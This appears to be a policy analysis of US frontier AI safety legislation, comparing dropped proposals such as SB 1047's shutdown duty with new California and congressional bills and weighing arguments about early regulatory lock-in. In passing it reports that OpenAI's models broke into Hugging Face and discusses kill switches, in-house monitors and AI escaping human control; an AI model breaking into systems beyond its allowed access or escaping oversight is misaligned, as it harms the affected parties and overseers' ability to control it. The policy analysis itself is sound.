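The enacted laws have not stopped legislators from proposing other designs. In the first week of December 2026, they proposed three bills in California and two in Congress that would take important safety decisions away from developers. None of these bills is law, and legislatures had already dropped earlier versions of many of the same ideas. It therefore matters why those ideas failed and whether the enacted laws make a second failure more likely.

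### What legislators dropped

Most of the dropped ideas failed before any state had a frontier safety law, so the laws can't have pushed them out.

According to CSIS, OpenAI openly called in 2023 for governments to license the most powerful models, but none of the six state bills CSIS compared would have done so. By May 2024 the largest companies had published frameworks, and the Seoul commitments gave governments an option that was easier to accept. This voluntary approach may have displaced licensing, but no statute did. Support for licensing also seems to have been weak anyway, since no legislator in those states sponsored it.

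California's SB 1047 got much further, passing both houses of the legislature. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation killed or injured someone or damaged property, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute. The bill covered models whose compute cost at least $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Operators of computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off the resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

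Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. His stated reason was that rules aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. That can't be the whole explanation, since SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers.

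The shutdown duty probably had the least support of any provision in SB 1047. CSIS calls it one of the bill's most controversial provisions and found it in none of the newer state bills. Even the European negotiators who wanted the strictest rules never considered a comparable duty. This lack of support is enough to explain why later American laws omit it, whether or not SB 53 had any influence.

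Legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, soon after Newsom's expert group had recommended such evaluations, and removed it before the final vote. Early that month, the bill was still mainly about a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, as its title in the committee's July analysis indicates. Illinois later required audits, so California's milder law did not prevent a stricter one elsewhere.

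New York's ban on unsafe releases is the only design that disappeared after California's SB 53 became law, so it is the best candidate for a design that SB 53 displaced. But industry already opposed such bans before SB 53, so the law probably influenced what replaced the ban more than whether the ban survived.

Several of these ideas have since come back. CSIS, whose review ended in June 2026, concluded that the "kill switch" had lost traction. A month later, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the federal government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill goes further than SB 1047 in letting the government order the shutdown itself.

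### California's new bills

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Developers would still publish a framework and report on their risks. Mowshowitz, who went through the text section by section, describes the bill as SB 53 with evaluators inside the companies and "actual enforcement". The main changes affect every part of the old design:

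- **Coverage.** The compute threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whatever their revenue.
- **Timing.** Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release.
- **Harms.** Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, would count as a catastrophic risk.
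- **Outside judgment.** The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says an emergency order could be used to contain a critical incident or make a company disclose information about one. Developers would have one hour to report an incident that put lives at imminent risk. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend California's rules to more companies and to model development.

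These changes would close some of the gaps in SB 53. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue once it trained a large enough model, and the lower threshold would cover a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

The lower threshold would soon become outdated, though. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 8 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 will take fewer than 10^25 by about November 2028. If AB 1 took effect in January 2028, the new threshold might cover that capability for less than a year. The spending test wouldn't fix this, because it applies only to companies that have already trained a model above the compute threshold.

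SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead limit a company's AI research regardless of what its individual models can do. Focal News reports that each quarter the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap on computing power for self-improving AI and the waiting period for new models. Companies would publish monthly reports on their use of computing power, and independent evaluators would check them.

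The office could also require a minimum share for reducing risks, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Before taking any of these steps, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

A cap on the share of computing power a company spends on self-improvement doesn't limit the amount it spends. If the state set the cap at 20 percent, a company with 100 units could use 20. If the company tripled its total to 300, it could use 60, and the office would have to cut the cap to about 6.7 percent to keep the amount at 20. Mowshowitz reports that the bill also allows direct limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would avoid this problem but require a reliable way to measure capabilities.

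SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. It is probably part of the package described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. A moratorium is the furthest of the three from the 2023–2024 design because it would leave the developer no decision to make about the work it covers.

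The politics have changed a great deal since SB 1047. Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December, one of which would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. Both Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new measures, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Their support doesn't commit them to signing any of these bills. The legislature won't begin its main work on the bills until 4 January 2027.

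### The bills in Congress

Congress has no frontier safety law to amend, so it could start from any design. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals with a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

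The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version of 23 July, which would have required frameworks, audits and incident reports depending on the developer's size, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

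Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bring back licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Schiff (2026) had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that the law should require every AI company to accept "truly independent monitors" on the inside.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim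 and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI draft nonetheless keeps the company-written framework, as Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) shows. Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules". To address this, the draft would have the government check the companies' work against its own standards.

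The draft's most serious weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, developers would have until December 2028 to comply. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth over those 18 months.

Other federal proposals are further from a vote or from the existing design. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty on companies to design safe products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). This resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. The proposal would have let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator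 Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### Which features would survive?

The table compares the main bills with the four features of the 2023–2024 design. It covers only what each bill would itself require, so the entry for SB 27 leaves out SB 53's framework duty, which would stay in force. "Probably" marks points that are unclear from the published summaries.

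| Bill | Covers single models | Relies on testing before release | Short list of catastrophes | Developer judges its own safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force, for comparison) | Mostly keeps | Mostly keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| AB 1 | Modifies: adds a test of research spending | Modifies: adds assessment before internal use | Modifies: adds self-improvement | Modifies: adds state-assigned evaluators and emergency orders |
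| SB 27 | Abandons: limits the company's use of computing power | Abandons: limits apply during research | Modifies: concentrates on self-improvement | Abandons: the state sets the limits |
| SB 11 | Abandons | Abandons | Probably modifies | Abandons |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Probably keeps | Probably keeps | Probably keeps | Modifies: outside verification, and the government can block a model |
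| MONITOR Act | Keeps | Keeps | Probably keeps | Abandons: release requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Modifies: can limit a company's growth in capabilities | Modifies: adds testing before internal use | Modifies: adds liability for unintended actions | Abandons: the government tests and sets standards |

All six bills would weaken or end the developer's power to judge its own safeguards, the feature that the enacted laws protect most firmly. More than a dozen organisations asked the Senate for the same change in a September letter published by ARI (2026), which called for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards.

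The bills would change the list of harms much less. Most of the additions concern AI that improves itself or acts outside human control, and none of the sponsors' summaries mentions lost jobs or discrimination. The SAFE AI draft's liability rule is broader, since it could apply to an unintended action that harmed only one person. Legislators may prefer to address gradual harms in separate laws, so the fact that the list has stayed short is weak evidence of lock-in.

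### Layering, or a first step?

AB 1 could be a case of layering, because it would keep SB 53's framework and add a lower threshold, more reports and outside evaluators. If the evaluators spent most of their time checking whether a company followed its own framework, the state would have put more people to work on the same document. AB 1 would also still use a compute threshold and so keep the assumption that training compute shows which models are dangerous, much as the NRC's Part 52 kept technical assumptions from Part 50.

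But SB 53 may also have made a second law easier to write and pass. Bauer-Kahan can point to a specific gap in its reporting rules, because it is unclear whether they required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 also gave the Office of Emergency Services a role in AI safety, and both AB 1 and SB 27 would give that office new powers instead of creating a new regulator.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is a sponsor of both bills. In November his office sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its testing properly. A law that gives officials authority over an industry also gives them expertise, and a reason to ask for more authority when their first powers prove too weak. Pierson's argument about increasing returns can therefore work in favour of stricter rules.

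A third explanation is that the existing laws had little influence either way. Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier and that events changed this. The record in Congress supports that view, because members had no federal frontier law to build on and still wrote bills at least as strict as AB 1. State and federal legislators had the summer's incidents and the change in public mood in common. However, members of Congress could also look to the state laws, so the comparison can't rule out those laws' influence.

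AB 1 keeps company-written frameworks, but that doesn't show that legislators felt unable to replace them. The SAFE AI draft in Congress also requires such frameworks, even though no federal statute protects them. They may be a useful part of a much stricter design, because an outside evaluator needs to know what a company plans to do and why it thinks this is safe.

The fear that a weak law will block a stronger one has come up again in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation just when Congress seemed ready to act. The two stricter bills that appeared less than seven weeks later don't refute him, because Congress had not enacted Anthropic's draft. California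 enacted a mild law and its legislature was considering a much stricter bill fourteen months later, but Congress might take far longer to return to the subject.

Proposing a bill is also much easier than passing one. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI draft has one Republican supporter. State legislatures have often removed the strictest provisions late in the process, as happened with the outside evaluation requirement in SB 53 between July and September 2025. CSIS describes such requirements as fragile when industry opposes them.

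AB 1 could lose its evaluators in the same way during 2027. If legislators removed them because companies disliked the oversight, the cause would be ordinary lobbying, which also defeated SB 1047 when there was no earlier law to defend. The evidence for lock-in would be stronger if legislators agreed that the evaluators would work and were worth their cost, but kept the old arrangement because developers, auditors and other states had already adapted to SB 53.

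## Is the fear of early lock-in overstated?

A supporter of SB 53 can accept that early rules tend to persist and still think California was right to pass a modest one in 2025. Waiting would have left other people's early choices in place.

### The internet's early choices

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, gives the fullest version of this argument. It uses the internet as its example of path dependence. The internet's first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another, and security problems appeared early. A 1976 article reported 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, but he lost control of it. Within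 a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines.

The government prosecuted Morris under a two-year-old computer crime law but did not fix the underlying weaknesses. Commercial providers then took over from defence researchers, and by 2002 so many kinds of organisation depended on the network that, in Bommasani and colleagues' account, the flaws were effectively locked in. They warn that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", and that this may also be true of AI.

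The history shows that an early design lasted even though people knew its faults, but not that anyone could have built a secure internet that was just as useful, which the strongest of Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence would require. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion article, draws the opposite lesson, crediting much of the internet's rise to permissive rules. Engineers also later added encryption on top of the old protocols. The cost estimates are inconsistent too. Bommasani and colleagues put the national damage at "millions of dollars annually" but consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, and even the lower percentage would be more than $200 billion.

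Still, waiting also has lasting effects that limit a legislature's later options. Without SB 53, the companies' own frameworks would have remained the default, and each company could have rewritten or dropped its framework at will. Courts would have dealt with any harm under general law, as they did with Morris. A legislature therefore can't use path dependence to decide when to act.

### Does disclosure lead to better laws?

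In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and several other organisations defend SB 53 as a first step. They think a disclosure law eases the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, because it gives the next legislature better evidence. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to build up independent evaluation, get fuller information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates its own research.

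They also concede part of the lock-in worry, because they expect California's first answers to two open questions to shape the state's approach "for years to come". The questions are how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. If the attorney general accepts a ten-page framework from one developer without comment, for example, others will conclude that ten pages are enough. An attorney general who demands fifty pages two years later will have to explain why, since the statute hasn't changed. Early enforcement can therefore make the law's requirements hard to change in practice, even if the legislature is willing to amend it.

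The researchers are close to the policy they are judging. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, which first outlined the "trust but verify" approach. One of the other writers has since moved to Anthropic, and another to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

SB 53 has produced little public evidence so far, and the state's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. The law also relies more on trust than on verification. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency alone is insufficient and that companies' claims must be independently verified, but the legislature removed outside audits from the bill before passing it. Disclosure can reveal that a company broke its promises, but it is less likely to reveal that every company relies on the same bad test, because nobody has to run a better one for comparison.

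A weak disclosure law might also satisfy the public's demand for action, so that a stronger one never follows. The California Report's history of tobacco regulation supports this objection, although the report uses that history to argue for more transparency. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous. Cigarette companies had lobbied for that warning and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The weaker federal rule then overrode the states' efforts.

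In 1970 Congress strengthened the one-line cigarette warning and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. Much of the harm came from the override of state law and the companies' long campaign to hide their own research findings, rather than from the warning itself. California's SB 53 doesn't stop other states from going further, and Illinois already has. The cigarette warning is therefore a better argument against a weak federal law that overrides the states than against SB 53.

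### Frameworks or exact tests?

The harm an early law can do also depends on what it locks in. Two people argued about this in 2025 in the LessWrong thread *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. Samin had accused Anthropic of lobbying against mandatory frameworks, based partly on a private meeting that nobody in the thread would describe. Others quoted Anthropic's public letter on SB 1047, which praised the bill for requiring every company to adopt a framework while leaving the details to the company.

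Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff speaking for himself, distinguished laws that require a company to have something like a safety framework from laws that dictate what the framework must require. He supported the first kind, including SB 1047. He thought that locking in "circa-2023 thinking" would have been a serious mistake, and that very specific rules would probably increase catastrophic risk on balance.

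Adam Scholl, a critic of Anthropic, asked when it would be a good time to lock in regulation. He doubted that framework laws would help at all, but he found it odd to say that it was too soon when Anthropic was trying to automate AI research and its chief executive expected models that would need its fourth level of safeguards to arrive between 2025 and 2028. Hatfield-Dodds replied that it made little sense to ask "when" without asking "what". Given the state of the art, he favoured framework and liability laws, and he would support exact tests if the science improved enough.

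Hatfield-Dodds makes the stronger case on exact tests, since Anthropic itself has dropped several of the precise rules in its 2023 policy. But his condition, that reliable tests exist, may not be met in time, since tests for biological risk are still inconclusive. If reliable tests are developed only after dangerous models are, a legislature that waits for them will act too late, which is roughly what Scholl feared.

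Hatfield-Dodds also endorsed a framework requirement and a duty of reasonable care. SB 1047, which was vetoed, included both, but SB 53, which California enacted, kept the framework requirement and dropped the duty. His argument therefore supports SB 1047 better than SB 53.

### What would have happened without SB 53?

*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) argued for taking an imperfect law when one is available. Salib was defending New York's RAISE Act in the version the legislature had just passed. He noted that several writers agreed on the need for laws against AI catastrophes but opposed each actual bill because its terms were vague or the state had too few people to enforce it, faults that every law has to some degree. If such bills failed, Salib expected worse law or none, since the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules and Congress was considering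 a ten-year ban on state ones.

He appears to have been mostly right about Congress, which eighteen months later had still not enacted a frontier safety law. After the Senate rejected the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, state legislators believed they had a window to act, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). But in December 2025, Reason (2025) reported that President Trump wanted to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, over objections from several Republicans. California's legislators had good reason to think they might not get another chance. The veto of SB 1047 and CSIS's finding that only modest state bills became law also suggest that a much stronger bill would have failed again.

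Without SB 53, there might still have been a law, because New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill three months before California acted. Governor Hochul might have vetoed that bill, or she might have negotiated her own milder version that kept more of it. Salib was also defending a bill that required developers to guard against unreasonable risks, a requirement New York later dropped. His argument applies to SB 53 only if a law without that requirement is still worth having.

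How much good the mild law does matters a great deal. Suppose a strong law would do 100 points of good and a mild one 20, and that once the mild law is in force, a strong one has a 10 percent chance of replacing it. Passing the mild law is then worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 28 points. Holding out for the strong law is better only if its chance of passing without the mild law is above 28 percent.

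| Value of the mild law | Chance that a strong law later replaces it | Holding out is better if a strong law's chance without it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 percent | 28 percent |
| 20 points | 30 percent | 44 percent |
| 5 points | 10 percent | 14.5 percent |
| 0 points | 10 percent | 10 percent |

The numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks SB 53 does some real good should oppose it only if it greatly reduces the chance of something better, while someone who thinks it does no good should oppose it if it reduces that chance even slightly. A mild law might also make a strong one more likely, for example because a regulator would already exist. In that case, the only reason to oppose the mild law would be the harm it does in the meantime.

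The record before 2026 suggests that the chance of a strong law was low. It probably rose after that summer's incidents. Members of Congress also wrote strict bills with no federal law to build on, so California might have considered something like AB 1 in December 2026 even without SB 53. If so, SB 53's main benefit was an extra year or two of disclosure and whistleblower protection. Its main drawback would be any votes AB 1 loses because legislators think they have already dealt with the problem.

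### Is there time for a second attempt?

In an early online debate about company frameworks, one participant argued that small measures tend to lead to larger ones, because an existing regulator is easy to give more work and hard to abolish, and new leaders like to pass laws of their own. People who fear a weak first law often assume that political attention is scarce, so a legislature that has just dealt with a subject won't return to it for years. The participant called this assumption a mistake.

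California's experience fits that view so far, since legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on a single day in December 2026, but this followed a summer of alarming incidents. American reactor rules went largely unrepaired for decades while few companies wanted to build reactors, and AI rules might also have gone unrepaired after a quiet year. Relying on incidents to prompt revisions is also risky, because the first serious incident might be the kind of catastrophe the law was meant to prevent.

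The speed of AI progress is a harder problem for defenders of the early laws. In late February 2025, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and by May it had released a model with them. The California Report came out as a draft in March and in final form in June, and the final version found that the evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown in those three months. Salib pointed out that language models had gone from "useless curiosities to elite computer programmers" in four years.

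Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If AB 1 passes in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. That would be 27 months after the signing, more than half of Salib's four years. This would be a quick correction for a legislature. Congress, for comparison, took about four years to strengthen the cigarette warning. But a rule can do harm without lasting for decades if the most dangerous models arrive in the first three years.

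Rapid AI progress was also a reason to pass a law in 2025. If California had waited for better evidence, employees there would have gone through 2026 without SB 53's protections. Rapid progress therefore best supports an early law that officials can update quickly, but California passed the law without the power to update it that way, which had been dropped.

### Why critics fear opposite mistakes

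Some critics expect early rules to be too strict. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that general superintelligence was 80 to 90 percent likely within 20 years. But he thought most proposals for governing it were premature and that heavy-handed rules could lock in poor outcomes. He preferred technical defences and private governance until the problem was clearer. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that early rules may favour the large companies that can best afford to comply. Those companies would then have less reason to develop technologies that threaten their existing business.

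Other critics expect early rules to be too weak. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a post by someone who had spent about ten months working on AI standards, argued that the core principles of company frameworks were wrong and should be abandoned. The author wanted every framework to state that such policies "should not be implemented as public policies" and to link to rules that would be sufficient. Scholl observed that Anthropic's chief executive liked these policies partly because they did so little to slow the company. These critics think codification gives official approval to documents that companies designed to be tolerable to themselves.

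The first group worries that an overly strict rule could prevent useful products that nobody will ever know about, and it expects regulators to gain power over time. The second group worries that an overly weak rule could allow a disaster, and it expects companies to keep the law roughly where it started. They can't both be right about the same law as a whole, because a weak first law will probably get stronger if regulators gain power and will probably stay weak if companies can hold it in place.

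But they could be right about different parts of it. Paperwork requirements are easy to add and the largest companies rarely object to them, whereas giving an outsider the power to reject a developer's safeguards meets much more resistance. If a law grew this way, the first group could object to its cost and the second to its tests. For example, it could require a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue to pay for an annual audit of tests that no longer detected anything.
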